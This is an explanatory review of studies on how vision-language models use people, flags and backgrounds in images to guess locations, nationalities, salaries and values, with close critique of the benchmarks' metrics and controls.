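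The researchers identified each country's characteristic words by finding terms that were frequent in a model's writing about locations there but rare in its writing about other countries. Claude Haiku 4.5's leading term for Taiwan was "Japanese", and Gemma 3's for Switzerland was "German". Haiku's terms for Egypt included "Tbilisi" and "Caucasus", which suggests a systematic confusion with Georgia. The paper claims that explanations for the countries with the most mistakes, including Mozambique and Thailand, contain no country-specific words, but its own leading terms for Thailand include "Bangkok" and the Chao Phraya river. Such lists can show which associations a model puts into words, but not how much a word like "weathered" affected an answer.

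Models that locate scenes well can still explain their answers poorly. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, named the right country for 90.4 and 88.4 percent of GeoRC's scenes, while the three experts scored between 90.0 and 97.3 percent. Newer models may do better. To grade the explanations, Talreja and colleagues used a language model that compared each point with an expert's and gave a combined score out of 100. Experts averaged 56.7 when graded against one another, because they often picked different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 22.4, only slightly more than the 18.1 for a language model that knew the location and invented clues without seeing the picture.

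The researchers observed that low-scoring explanations tend to name a country first and then add reasons for it. If so, a cue in the explanation may have had no influence on the guess. In FairLocator, asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason through the image raised its accuracy in naming cities only from 61 to 63 percent, which is consistent with this possibility. In one answer, the model listed tropical vegetation, the angle of the sun, possibly African buildings and a well-kept road. It added that no licence plates or signs were clearly visible, and then named Kano, in northern Nigeria. The answer was correct, but the listed cues would fit many other cities.

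## People inserted into an unchanged scene

*GeoBiaset*, a benchmark from the University of Florence, tests whether the person in a picture changes a model's guess about where it was taken. Its researchers inserted a person into the foreground of photographs with known coordinates and asked models to locate the scenes again. The correct location stays the same regardless of who is inserted.

### Twenty-eight versions of each photograph

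The researchers hand-picked 329 photographs from two standard geolocation collections, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. They left out pictures that already had a person in the foreground. For each photograph they generated 28 edited versions, one for every combination of seven race categories, two genders and two kinds of attire, repeating a combination only to replace a faulty image. This gave 9,212 edited images, or 9,541 with the originals.

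The faces and categories come from *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a collection of 108,501 faces sorted into White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. An image-editing model received the photograph, a reference face and a prompt that named the person's race, gender and age. The prompt also included instructions to keep the lighting and background and to make the person look as if they belonged in the scene. In half of the versions, the prompt named a garment from a list of typical clothing for the group, such as a kimono, a sari, or jeans and a T-shirt. In the other half, the prompt did not specify clothing, so the editing model could still choose stereotyped clothes.

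The editing model redrew the whole picture, so the background changed too. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the backgrounds averaged 0.68.

The researchers tested seven systems, three of which specialise in geolocation. GeoCLIP matches images with coordinates much as CLIP matches images with captions, while Img2Loc and G3 retrieve similar photographs with known locations and then use a multimodal model to predict the location. The other four are DeepSeek-VL, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V, which are small, general-purpose vision-language models with open weights.

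### Three measures of a moved guess

Each race category *r* has a region $R_r$, which is a list of countries. Let $\hat{G}$ be the model's guess for the original photograph, $\hat{G}^r$ its guess after the insertion of a person from group *r*, and $R_s$ the region where the scene really lies. The researchers define three Person-Origin Perturbation Indicators, or POPI:

$$
\text{POPI-Attack}(r) = P(\hat{G}^r \in R_r \mid \hat{G} \notin R_r)
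$$

$$
\text{POPI-Help}(r) = P(\hat{G}^r \in R_s \mid \hat{G} \notin R_s)
$$

$$
\text{POPI-Distraction}(r) = P(\hat{G}^r \notin R_s \mid \hat{G} \in R_s)
$$

POPI-Attack is the share of scenes initially placed outside the group's region that the model moves into it. POPI-Help is the share of scenes initially placed in a wrong region that the model moves to the right one. POPI-Distraction is the share of scenes initially placed in the right region that the model moves out of it.

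Suppose a model correctly places a fjord in Norway, then guesses Japan when an East Asian person is added in front of it. The new guess counts towards both POPI-Attack and POPI-Distraction. A guess of Chile would count only towards POPI-Distraction, because POPI-Attack measures only changes towards the place associated with the altered cue.

### Accuracy with and without the person

The researchers call a guess correct at continent level if it falls within 2,500 km of the true location.

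| System | Original | With a person | Relative drop | POPI-Attack | POPI-Help | POPI-Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 81.9% | 55.3% | 33% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 30.7% |
| Img2Loc | 70.3% | 37.5% | 47% | 34.5% | 24.3% | 36.2% |
| G3 | 81.6% | 47.8% | 41% | 28.1% | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 64.7% | 51.5% | 20% | 18.2% | 19.3% | 18.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.0% | 43.2% | 25% | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
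| Qwen3-VL | 79.3% | 65.3% | 18% | 17.8% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 82.8% | 69.2% | 16% | 16.2% | 14.8% | 16.4% |

The drops of 16 to 47 percent are averages over all edited images, including the one in seven where the inserted people's group matches the scene. The abstract, however, attributes the drops to people whose group does not match the scene.

The dedicated systems lost more accuracy than the general models, and the difference was larger at finer scales. Within 25 km of the true location, G3's accuracy fell from 45.8 to 13.3 percent, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 24.2 to 19.2 percent. Img2Loc and G3 probably lost accuracy because a large figure in the foreground changes which stored photographs look similar to the picture, but the researchers did not test this. The general models may have lost less partly because they were prompted to use architecture, vegetation, road markings,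 signs and other features of the scene, with no mention of people. A prompt that includes pedestrians among the clues, like the one in FairLocator, might produce larger shifts.

The effect persisted in three larger open models, with 27 to 38 billion parameters, which lost 16 to 22 percent of their continent-level accuracy. The tests included none of the leading commercial models.

A landmark in the background reduced the shifts in all seven systems. GeoCLIP's POPI-Distraction was 26.0 percent with a landmark and 33.2 percent without one, and its POPI-Help was 9.2 percent with a landmark and 27.1 percent without one. This fits Bayes' rule, since the same cue moves a guess further when the other evidence is weak. But the shifts may also be larger without a landmark because the inserted person covers the only useful clue in the scene.

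### Separating the person from what the person hides

An inserted person hides part of the scene, and the editing model alters the rest. Either change could lower accuracy even if the model being tested ignored the person. To measure both effects, the researchers used a segmentation program to outline each inserted person and filled the outline with black. They then blacked out the same area of the original photograph.

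GeoCLIP's continent-level accuracy was 81.9 percent on the originals and 73.4 percent on the blacked-out originals, so hiding that part of the scene lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. On the blacked-out edits, it was 72.7 percent. The two blacked-out versions differ only in their backgrounds, so the altered background accounts for that 0.7-point drop. When the person in the edits was visible, accuracy fell a further 17.4 points, to 55.3 percent, because of the person's appearance in the picture.

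The researchers blurred the face in the edited images to split these 17.4 points between the face and other cues. Blurring raised accuracy by 8.4 points, so they attribute that much of the drop to the face and the other 9.0 points to non-facial cues such as clothing, skin and posture. The rest of the total 26.6-point drop consists of 8.5 points for hidden scenery and 0.7 for the altered background.

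The split depends on how one fills the outline. The researchers also tried uniform grey and a heavy blur, and their accuracy figures give these amounts in percentage points:

| Fill | Hidden scenery | Altered background | Visible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.5 | 0.7 | 17.4 |
| Grey | 8.3 | 1.9 | 16.4 |
| Blur | 5.2 | 5.8 | 15.6 |

The altered background appears to matter much more with the blurred fill. But a blurred figure keeps some of its colours, including skin and clothes, so the person may account for part of the 5.8 points. The visible person's share is more stable, at roughly 60 to 65 percent of the drop under all three fills. The control covers only GeoCLIP, and the drop may divide differently for the general models.

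The researchers' conclusion that about 65 percent of the drop comes from the person's demographic features is more specific than the masking control supports. A visible person differs from a black shape in many ways unrelated to race. For example, a person makes the picture look like a portrait or a holiday snapshot, and GeoCLIP may have learned that such pictures come from certain places. Attributing the drop to race requires comparing people from different groups in the same scenes.

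### Clothing and blurred faces

The clothing and blurring results do compare groups. The table shows how many percentage points GeoCLIP's continent-level accuracy changes when the editing prompt adds typical clothing and when the researchers blur the face.

| Inserted person | Typical clothing added | Face blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −15.5 | +8.8 |
| East Asian | −10.6 | +9.2 |
| Southeast Asian | −9.0 | +7.9 |
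| Latino | −5.4 | +11.7 |
| Indian | −3.6 | +8.8 |
| White | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| Middle Eastern | +0.4 | +10.7 |

Clothing had a large effect for some groups and almost none for others. The small change for White people is easy to explain, because their list contains trench coats, suits and jeans, which people wear worldwide. The list for Black people combines suits and hoodies with West African garments such as the agbada, a wide-sleeved robe. The result for Middle Eastern people is harder to explain, since robes and headscarves are also distinctive. Qwen3-VL showed a similar pattern, with typical clothing lowering its accuracy by 13.7 points for Southeast Asian people and 8.6 for Black people, but by less than half a point for White and Middle Eastern people. These figures probably understate the influence of clothing, because the versions without a named garment may already contain stereotyped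 clothes.

Blurring the face helped by 8 to 12 points for six of the groups but by only 1.7 points for White people. This difference suggests that GeoCLIP responds to what the face looks like, because blurring should help about equally for every group if only the presence of a face mattered. Inserting White people may also have changed its guesses less, which would leave less for blurring to correct.

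Blurring the face is a weak remedy. It raised average accuracy from 55.3 to about 63.7 percent, still far below the 81.9 percent for the original scenes. It cannot restore the scenery behind the person, and it leaves the clothes, arms and posture visible. Blacking out the whole figure worked better, raising accuracy to 72.7 percent. Someone who blurs a friend's face in a holiday picture to protect the friend's privacy also makes it easier for a system like GeoCLIP to work out where the friend was.

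### Does the guess move towards the group's region?

Any person in the foreground may disturb a guess, and a disturbed guess has to land somewhere. Some guesses will land in a group's region whoever the person is, and POPI-Attack counts these as well. To remove them, one can insert people from other groups into the same scenes and subtract the share of guesses that reach the region anyway:

$$
P(\hat{G}^{r} \in R_r \mid \hat{G} \notin R_r) - P(\hat{G}^{\text{other}} \in R_r \mid \hat{G} \notin R_r)
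$$

In an invented example, a model places 100 scenes outside East Asia. Adding an East Asian person moves 30 of its guesses to East Asia, and adding a person from another group moves 18. POPI-Attack is 30 percent, but only 12 percentage points are specific to the East Asian person. The other 18 show that the model's guesses change easily when a person is added, perhaps because it often names East Asian places when uncertain.

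*GeoBiaset* has the images for this comparison, since each scene comes in four versions with a given group and 24 with other groups, but its appendices do not include the result. They give POPI rates by group only for GeoCLIP. POPI-Attack was highest for Black people, at 37.1 percent, and lowest for White people, at 16.5 percent; the other groups were between 28.7 and 33.0 percent. Each group is scored only against its own region, so no table shows, for example, how often a White person moves a guess to Africa. The code and images are public, so others could count this. A full table of seven groups by seven regions would be better than a single average for "other" groups, because a Southeast Asian person may also pull guesses towards East Asia, and the average would hide part of the effect.

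If the inserted person's group had no influence on where a guess lands, the POPI-Attack rate averaged over all seven regions could not be much above one in six, or 17 percent, even if every guess moved. The regions do not overlap, so a guess that leaves one can land in at most one of the other six. A single region could reach 18 percent, as in the example, but all seven could hardly average that. GeoCLIP's POPI-Attack rate averages 29.3 percent across the groups. Taken at face value, at least 12 points of this depend on who the person is, and probably more, since many guesses did not move at all.

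The reported figures do not seem to follow the printed formulas. For every system and every group, POPI-Attack equals one seventh of POPI-Help plus six sevenths of POPI-Distraction, to within a tenth of a point. The formulas would not produce this fixed relation, because their denominators depend on where each model first placed the scenes. One seventh is also the share of scenes that lie in any one group's region, so the researchers may have divided the scenes by whether the person's group matched the location. These inferences from the arithmetic are tentative until someone recalculates the rates.

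The researchers checked whether large regions inflate the results. When they gave small regions more weight, GeoCLIP's POPI-Attack rose to 33.7 percent. This rules out region size as the source of the high average, but the rate still includes guesses that would have landed in the same region anyway. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, reasoning that repeated runs would barely differ. A different selection of scenes could still change the rates, especially for results based on the 47 scenes from one region.

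*When Tom Eats Kimchi* (Kim, Thu and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language models on pictures of people with food, clothing or festivals from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study used an editing model to replace each person with an African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian one, then asked the three models which country or culture the food, clothing or festival came from. Accuracy was 7.64 percent lower on the edited pictures on average, but only 2.04 percent lower when the new person resembled the country's majority population, such as an East Asian person eating Korean food.

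Both figures include the damage that editing does, so the gap between them is more informative than either alone. The gap may still not be entirely due to ethnicity, since Kim and colleagues note that replacing a person with a similar one changes the picture less. Changing the person usually had little effect on British and American items, but GPT-4o's accuracy on some Azerbaijani items fell by more than 40 points. The models presumably knew the Azerbaijani items less well and relied more on the person. That reliance is unjustified here, because a dish like kimchi is Korean regardless of who is eating it.

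### What a person can tell about a place

The people in a photograph provide some real information about where it was taken. Most people live in the country where they were born; the United Nations counts 304 million international migrants, 3.7 percent of the world's population. Appearance and dress also differ between countries. One could therefore argue that a model is right to let a person in the photograph influence its guess.

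An older experiment supports the premise. In *An Analysis of Human-Centered Geolocation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to identify which of 12 places, mostly cities in North America and Europe, a fashion or portrait photograph came from. Random guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time. Their best network was right 22 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the collection, when the photographs were cropped to the person. Using the full photographs added only four to six percentage points. Volunteers who saw the full photographs were right about 12 percent of the time.

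The network may have learned less about places than these figures suggest. When the researchers increased the number of places from 12 to 164, its accuracy on cropped pictures hardly changed. They explain that few people post from the smaller places, which makes those places easier to tell apart. Their explanation suggests that the network partly recognised individual people or their style of photography. The cropped pictures also included clothes and some background, so the results do not show how well the network could identify a place from a face alone.

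The objection limits what an accuracy drop can prove. In *GeoBiaset*, every group appears equally often in every scene, so the person doesn't help identify the country. Even a model that relied on people's appearance exactly as much as is justified in ordinary photographs would lose accuracy there. An accuracy drop shows that the model uses the person as a cue, but not that it relies on the cue too much, which is what stereotyping would require.

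How far a person's appearance should shift a guess about location depends on the set of pictures. In another invented example, the buildings in a scene make a European city nine times as likely as an East Asian one. If people who look East Asian are 30 times as common on the streets of the East Asian city, seeing one raises that city's chance from 10 to 77 percent. But the person in a foreground portrait is often a traveller. If the ratio in portraits is only six to one, the chance rises to just 40 percent, and the European city remains the better guess. Nobody has measured these ratios for the kind of photographs in the benchmark.

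The landmark scenes are the best evidence that GeoCLIP gives people too much weight, because a famous building should indicate the location more strongly than any passer-by could. Of the landmark scenes GeoCLIP had placed in the right region, it placed 26 percent in the wrong one after a person was inserted. The person may have covered the landmark in some of them, and repeating the masking control on these scenes alone would show how many.

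### The race categories and their regions

The categories in these experiments describe how people look to observers. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the United States census categories and divided some of them further. They treated Latino as a race that observers can judge from a face, although the census and many people who use the word treat it as an ethnicity. Three crowd workers labelled each face, and the researchers kept the label if two agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded it if those workers also disagreed. People whose appearance fits none of the categories well are therefore more likely to be missing from the dataset.

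Other collections use the same racial category names for different sets of faces. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a separate classifier on each of four collections and had all four label the same faces. The classifiers often disagreed, and agreement was most common for people who fitted a stereotype. Among people annotators had labelled White, it was most likely for those with blond hair. Khan and Fu also point out that "South Asian" should include people from north-east India, some of whom look East Asian to many observers.

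In *GeoBiaset*, the editing model receives a real face and the name of the race, and it may make the person look even more typical of that race. The resulting shifts in guesses therefore reflect responses to people who look typical of a category. A randomly chosen person from Peru or Morocco might change a guess less.

The choice of countries in each region also affects the rates. The benchmark assigns "Black" to the African continent, including Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. It assigns Haiti and Jamaica to "Latino" and the United States to "White". According to the United Nations' *Learn & Participate* page on people of African descent, about 200 million people who identify themselves as such live in the Americas. If adding a Black person to a scene changes a model's guess from Norway to another country, POPI-Attack counts the change when the new guess is Morocco but not when it is Jamaica.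 Some countries, including Turkey, Singapore and the Czech Republic, belong to no region. The researchers describe the regions as measurement tools, not as claims about where people belong.

### Faces matched with country names

The retrieval study by Madasu and colleagues left out the scene and used four CLIP-like or related models to match faces with captions such as "A person from China". It also added trait words to the captions, as in "A lazy person from Japan", to see whether the models link good or bad traits with particular countries.

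BLIP-2, the model with the most concentrated answers, mostly chose the same few countries whatever the trait. For South Asian faces, it chose Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people, most often for 11 of the 12 traits, including "honest" (83 percent of faces) and "lazy" (99 percent). It chose Jordan for 99 percent of Middle Eastern faces with "honest" and 98 percent with "dangerous". These results show a strong preference for certain country names, but not that the model associates Bhutanese people with laziness.

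With a baseline caption that named no trait, BLIP-2 chose the Democratic Republic of Congo for Black faces 80 percent of the time. The share was 86 percent when the caption included "criminal" and 91 percent when it included "hardworking". Madasu and colleagues' table lists Ethiopia for "lazy" and "dangerous", although they write that the model associated all the negative traits with the Democratic Republic of Congo.

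The choice of faces also affected the results. On a second collection, which consists of generated pictures, BLIP-2 matched only 46 percent of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo. Because each group had its own list of countries, a model could apparently never match a Middle Eastern face with Germany. The study can therefore show which country a model prefers within a region the researchers chose, but not whether a face would move a guess from one region to another.

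## Flags and changed backgrounds: from a setting to a nationality

*GeoBiaset* changed the person in a fixed scene, while other researchers have changed the surroundings of the same person or object, for example by putting a Brazilian flag beside a Filipino dish or moving a man from a German setting to a Moroccan one. These changes don't alter the dish's origin or the man's nationality, so if a model's answer about either changes, the surroundings influenced it.

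### A flag beside a dish

In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), Irawan, Hanif and colleagues built a benchmark called ConfusedTourist from pictures of 243 cultural items from 57 countries: 181 dishes, 38 traditional garments and 24 musical instruments. They matched each item with another of the same kind from a different country, then added that country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both to the original item's picture. They chose some matches because the countries were neighbours and others because the items had similar descriptions, such as lemper from Indonesia and sushi from Japan, both rice dishes that often come in a wrapping. Other matches were as dissimilar or as distant as possible.

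The researchers added the cues in two ways. The simpler was to paste a small flag into the top right corner of the picture or a small photograph of a landmark into the bottom left. Each was at most a fifth of the picture's width and a fifth of its height, or 4 percent of its area. The other was to have Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redraw the picture with the flag or landmark as part of the scene. The benchmark has 5,451 images, including the originals.

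The study tested 14 model settings, eight from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families and six from the open Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. The prompt asked for the item's original name and the country from which it "originally comes", so where the picture was taken was irrelevant.

Accuracy fell for every model. A pasted flag lowered it by up to 18.4 percent and a pasted landmark by up to 6.9 percent. Using both never lowered accuracy by more than the two separate drops combined. The redrawn pictures lowered accuracy by 17.3 percent on average, compared with 8.4 percent for the pasted ones. Letting models reason at length before answering did not clearly reduce these drops.

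Landmarks pasted into a corner had the same maximum size as the flags but did much less harm, so most of the flag's effect probably comes from its being a flag, not from the disturbance of pasting something into the picture. The redrawn pictures are harder to interpret. Irawan and colleagues gave 130 of them an average quality rating of 4.49 out of 5, but the editing model may also have changed the item itself, such as a bowl of stew. Some of the extra damage could come from the item becoming harder to recognise.

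The added cues also reduced accuracy on the country more than on the item's name. This suggests that models sometimes named a dish correctly but assigned it to the wrong country, although accuracy on names started lower and so had less room to fall. Counting the answers that pair a correct name with the flag's country would show whether this happened. Those answers would be the clearest failures in the benchmark, because a model that can identify adobo doesn't need a flag to work out where it comes from.

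### Did the answer follow the flag?

Lower accuracy alone does not show that the answers moved towards the flag's country. To measure this, the researchers calculated a "distraction likelihood", the share of a model's wrong answers that name the country of the added cue:

$$
DL = P(\text{answer names the cue's country} \mid \text{answer is wrong})
$$

Less accurate models tended to have a higher distraction likelihood, with a correlation of −0.76 across models and regions. But the Qwen models, though more accurate than InternVL3.5, followed the cue more often when they were wrong.

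Like POPI-Attack in *GeoBiaset*, the measure includes answers that would have named the cue's country even without the cue. Subtracting the rate at which a model names that country for the original picture would correct for this. The problem matters most for the close matches, where the flag belongs to the country a model is most likely to confuse with the right one. For the distant matches, an answer that names the flag's country is hard to explain without the flag.

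When models were wrong but did not follow the cue, they favoured a few countries. GPT-5 named India in 9.1 percent of these cases, China in 6.7 percent and Japan in 3.0 percent, and India and China were among the three most frequent wrong answers for every other model. Models also overused India as an answer in Kadiyala and colleagues' tests on shared photographs. *When East Asia Loses Its Names*, a study of captions for objects from China, Japan and Korea, describes a related "neighborhood effect", in which models attribute objects from less represented countries to a more dominant neighbour. A flag may therefore have more influence on items that a model recognises poorly. GPT-5's accuracy fell most in parts of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa.

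Outside a benchmark, following the flag may not be a mistake. A flag beside a plate of food is good evidence of its origin, because restaurants and festival stalls put up flags to advertise a cuisine. In an invented example, a dish looks 90 times as likely to be Filipino as Brazilian, and Brazilian flags are 30 times as common beside Brazilian food as beside Filipino food. A Brazilian flag beside the dish lowers the odds from 90 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the Philippines is still the better answer. If the flags were 200 times as common, Brazil would be the better answer. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so the benchmark results can't prove that models overestimate it. They do show that a cue covering 4% of a picture can outweigh the object itself, and that models often fail to separate an object's origin from what is next to it.

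### Attention to the flag

Irawan and colleagues also examined attention weights, the numbers in a model that set how much each token draws on the others, including image patches. In a picture of adobo with a Brazilian flag, the flag received much more attention than the food. The researchers conclude that such shifts in attention explain the fall in accuracy.

This is weak evidence that the flag caused the answer. A model may attend to a flag to identify it and then give it little weight. Flags are also bright and simple, so they might attract attention in pictures that the model gets right. Attention varies between layers, and information from the flag can reach the answer through other tokens. The heatmaps also come from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers chose because its errors consistently followed the cue, and a model that the cue misleads less often might attend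 to flags just as much.

The change in the answer is stronger evidence than the attention heatmap because it comes from an intervention. If a model answers "Philippines" for the original picture and "Brazil" once the flag is added, and this happens reliably over many items and flags, the flag changed the answer, whatever the heatmap looks like. Attention can suggest how the flag changed the answer, but testing that hypothesis requires another intervention, such as blocking attention to the flag's patches and checking whether the original answer returns.

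The researchers tried changing the prompt. They found that a small set of tokens, including system tokens and words about geography, directed much of the model's attention. Removing these tokens raised accuracy and moved attention back towards the item. But removing words also changes the question, and in one case involving clothing, a corrected prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one. A simpler control would leave the prompt alone and replace the flag with an invented one. If accuracy fell just as far as with a real flag, models would be reacting to the presence of any flag and not to the country it stands for.

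### Reasons in words

The models' written reasoning sometimes cites the flag. In one trace, Gemini linked a robe's wide sleeves and embroidery to West or Central Africa, then chose the Democratic Republic of Congo because of the flag. It more often dismissed landmarks as unrelated to the object. When a flag and a landmark pointed to the same country, it treated each as support for the other, and for one embroidered blouse it concluded "Definitely Romania". The two cues were not independent, because the same researchers had added both to the picture.

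*Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025) looks for similar shortcuts without altering any pictures. Yu, Zhao and colleagues collected 77 photographs of fire: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of festivals elsewhere and ten of emergencies such as wildfires. They asked nine models to identify "the cultural event or tradition" and give its name and general category, then checked the answers for signs of cultural knowledge or of labelling a scene a festival because it contained fire.

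| Festival | Country | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 60% | 100% |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 0% | 100% |
| Guy Fawkes Night | United Kingdom | 0% | 100% |
| Lewes Bonfire | United Kingdom | 0% | 70% |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 0% | 43% |
| Sadeh | Iran | 0% | 14% |
| Samhuinn | United Kingdom | 0% | 10% |
| Huobajie | China | 0% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards Western festivals. However, models recognised Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, less often than the Andean festival Inti Raymi, so a festival's fame explains the order at least as well as whether it is Western. The samples are also tiny. Every score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of a third, which suggests only three photographs were used.

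The images of emergencies are more direct evidence of a shortcut. Some models identified them as Guy Fawkes Night, Burning Man or Las Fallas, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B mislabelled three of the ten. The prompt encouraged these errors by assuming that each image showed a cultural event. The researchers acknowledge this and defend it as a stress test. A neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?" might produce far fewer errors.

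The models' explanations offer limited insight. For one wildfire, Qwen said the flames resembled the bonfires of Guy Fawkes Night, which only restates the visual shortcut. The paper illustrates real cultural knowledge with an answer in which GPT-4o identifies Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people, from the clothing. But its accuracy table gives GPT-4o zero for Huobajie, so this answer cannot be typical of the model's performance. As with the geolocation explanations, the stated reason may also have played no part in producing the label.

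### The same person in eight countries

A mistake about a dish harms few people, but the same kind of inference matters more when a model makes it about a person in the picture. Howard, Su and Fraser created a dataset to study this in 2026. *Cultural counterfactuals*, a summary from Thoughtworks, the technology company where two of them work, describes how they made the dataset and what they found.

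The researchers started with real photographs of places without people, already labeled with a religion, a country or an income level. They then generated 7,200 pictures of people from 144 descriptions that combined race, age and gender, and used an editing model to insert each person into several places. Each set of images shows one person in every setting of a given kind.

| Kind of setting | Settings | Images | Sets |
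|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, Shinto | 30,978 | 5,163 |
| Nationality | Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Morocco, South Africa, United States | 21,352 | 2,669 |
| Income | Low, middle, high | 7,497 | 2,499 |

The researchers used CLIP to compare each new image with its two sources and discarded any that differed too much. They also removed the person from each picture and had a Qwen2.5-VL model identify the remaining setting. If it failed, they tried again with new random seeds or a different photograph.

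The second check removes settings in Morocco or Germany that the Qwen model did not recognise as such, so the dataset probably overrepresents typical scenery. The models could respond less strongly to an ordinary suburb of Casablanca. The tested models include a smaller one from the Qwen family, which may have had an advantage in recognising the settings.

The researchers collected more than nine million answers from five families of open models. They asked for keywords about the person, a suitable salary or rent, and longer texts, which they scored for toxicity. For the numerical questions, they took the difference between a person's figure in one setting and the same person's average across all settings. If a model gives a woman an average salary of $50,000 across the eight countries and $44,000 in Morocco, the Moroccan setting lowers her figure by $6,000. Averaging these differences over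 all the people cancels out the model's associations with individual faces.

Changing only the background changed the salaries and rents the models suggested, but the settings that raised or lowered them varied by model, so the eight countries have no common ranking. Thoughtworks also reports that the most toxic answers were concentrated on particular religions and poor surroundings, and that some backgrounds made models refuse much more often.

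It is hard to tell from the salary results whether a model is inferring nationality. Wages and rents are lower in India than in Germany, so a model that takes the background as the place of work should suggest different figures even if it assumes nothing about the person's nationality. A test for that assumption would have to fix the job and its location in the prompt, for example by stating that the applicant in the photograph will work in Chicago. A picture taken in Mumbai should then have no effect on the suggested salary.

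### From a country to a person's values

In a follow-up study, *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) used the same images and asked six open models to list the moral, ethical and political values of the person shown. These should depend much less on where the person is standing, so the study measured how much the lists changed between settings. If two lists contain eight different values between them and share two, their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. Sensitivity is one minus the average overlap, so it is 0 when the lists never change and 1 when they have nothing in common.

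The researchers then compared the models with people's answers in two international surveys, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey. They used authority, loyalty and sanctity, three themes on which the surveys agree well. A correlation of 1 means the model ranks the countries on a theme in the same order as the survey.

| Model | Sensitivity of moral values to country | Correlation, Moral Foundations | Correlation, World Values |
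|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

LLaVA and Molmo have the highest sensitivities, but their lists varied almost as much when the setting stayed the same, and this random variation accounts for at least 98 percent of their apparent sensitivity. Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest sensitivity, and nearly all of the change in its lists came from the setting. The correlations also need caution because they cover at most eight countries. LLaVA and Molmo have the two best correlations with the World Values Survey even though the setting hardly affects their answers, so at least some of these correlations are probably due to chance.

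For countries, the researchers found that a sentence naming the setting often worked as well as the picture, and sometimes produced a better match with the Moral Foundations survey. The model seems to use the image mainly to identify the country. It then attributes to the person the values it associates with the country's name.

In three of the six models, the person's appearance interfered with this step. When the setting was American, Gemma-3's comparisons of the United States with other countries matched the survey 81 to 94 percent of the time for people of five perceived races, but only 61 percent of the time for people who looked Middle Eastern. The corresponding figures were 72 to 86 percent and 56 percent for Molmo, and 92 to 97 percent and 81 percent for Qwen3.6. Poor editing does not seem to be the reason, since the images of Middle Eastern people were the most faithful to their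 sources. These models apparently gave an American setting less weight when the person looked Middle Eastern.

In the World Values Survey, people with lower incomes support authority more, but all six models attributed more authority-related values to people in wealthy surroundings. The models therefore reversed a real difference rather than exaggerating it, as a stereotype does in Bordalo and colleagues' sense. The reversal was weaker without the picture, with the average correlation changing from −0.54 to −0.18 in the four models that could be compared.

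Commercial models may also be more sensitive to surroundings than to faces. Zhao and Yamasaki (2025) tested closed models on pairs of images that differed in one attribute irrelevant to the question. Attributes such as the environment or a person's social behaviour distorted the models' decisions more than demographic attributes did.

### The people whom surroundings misdescribe

Suppose 100 people are walking down a street in country A, of whom 80 are citizens, 12 are foreign residents and 8 are tourists. A model that assigns everyone country A's nationality is right 80 percent of the time, which may look respectable in a benchmark. But all of its errors are about foreigners, so it will misidentify someone who lives abroad in one photograph after another.

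Better geolocation does not solve this, and may only make the model more confident when it misdescribes the 20. If the model also used faces, it might recognise a few of the tourists, but it would also start to treat citizens from ethnic minorities as visitors. The American results for people who looked Middle Eastern suggest that some models already give the setting less weight for one such group.

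A model that correctly identifies a minority citizen's nationality can still misdescribe them if it infers their religion or customs from it. For example, it might assume that a Moroccan Christian is Muslim. Inferring nationality from place, and then culture from nationality, can introduce an error at each step, and these errors affect people who differ from the majority around them.

These experiments measured models' answers but did not track whether those answers harmed anyone. The salary question indicates how they could. If an employer's software used an applicant's photograph when suggesting pay, a holiday background might affect the amount.

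### Refusing, hedging or answering

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* describes a test for ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image and text do not justify. The test covers questions such as "what job does she have?" about a photograph of a woman. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse such questions about people, as well as requests to identify someone or state sensitive traits such as age and race. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the model refused 100 percent of the requests for ungrounded inferences.

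The card does not list nationality, but guessing someone's nationality from the street behind them fits the definition. OpenAI also measured how well the model could name a city and warned that this could expose people who wanted to keep their location private, but it did not include geolocation among the requests it listed for refusal. It therefore treated "Which country is this?" differently from "Which country is she from?", although the model may use the same background to answer both.

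More recent models differ in whether they answer. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model from 2026, refused more than 90 percent of Howard and colleagues' questions about people's values, while Qwen3.6-27B, from the same year, answered them. The researchers argue that refusing may be the better response when a question is about an individual, because even a model that reproduces survey averages perfectly has no basis for attributing them to the person in a picture.

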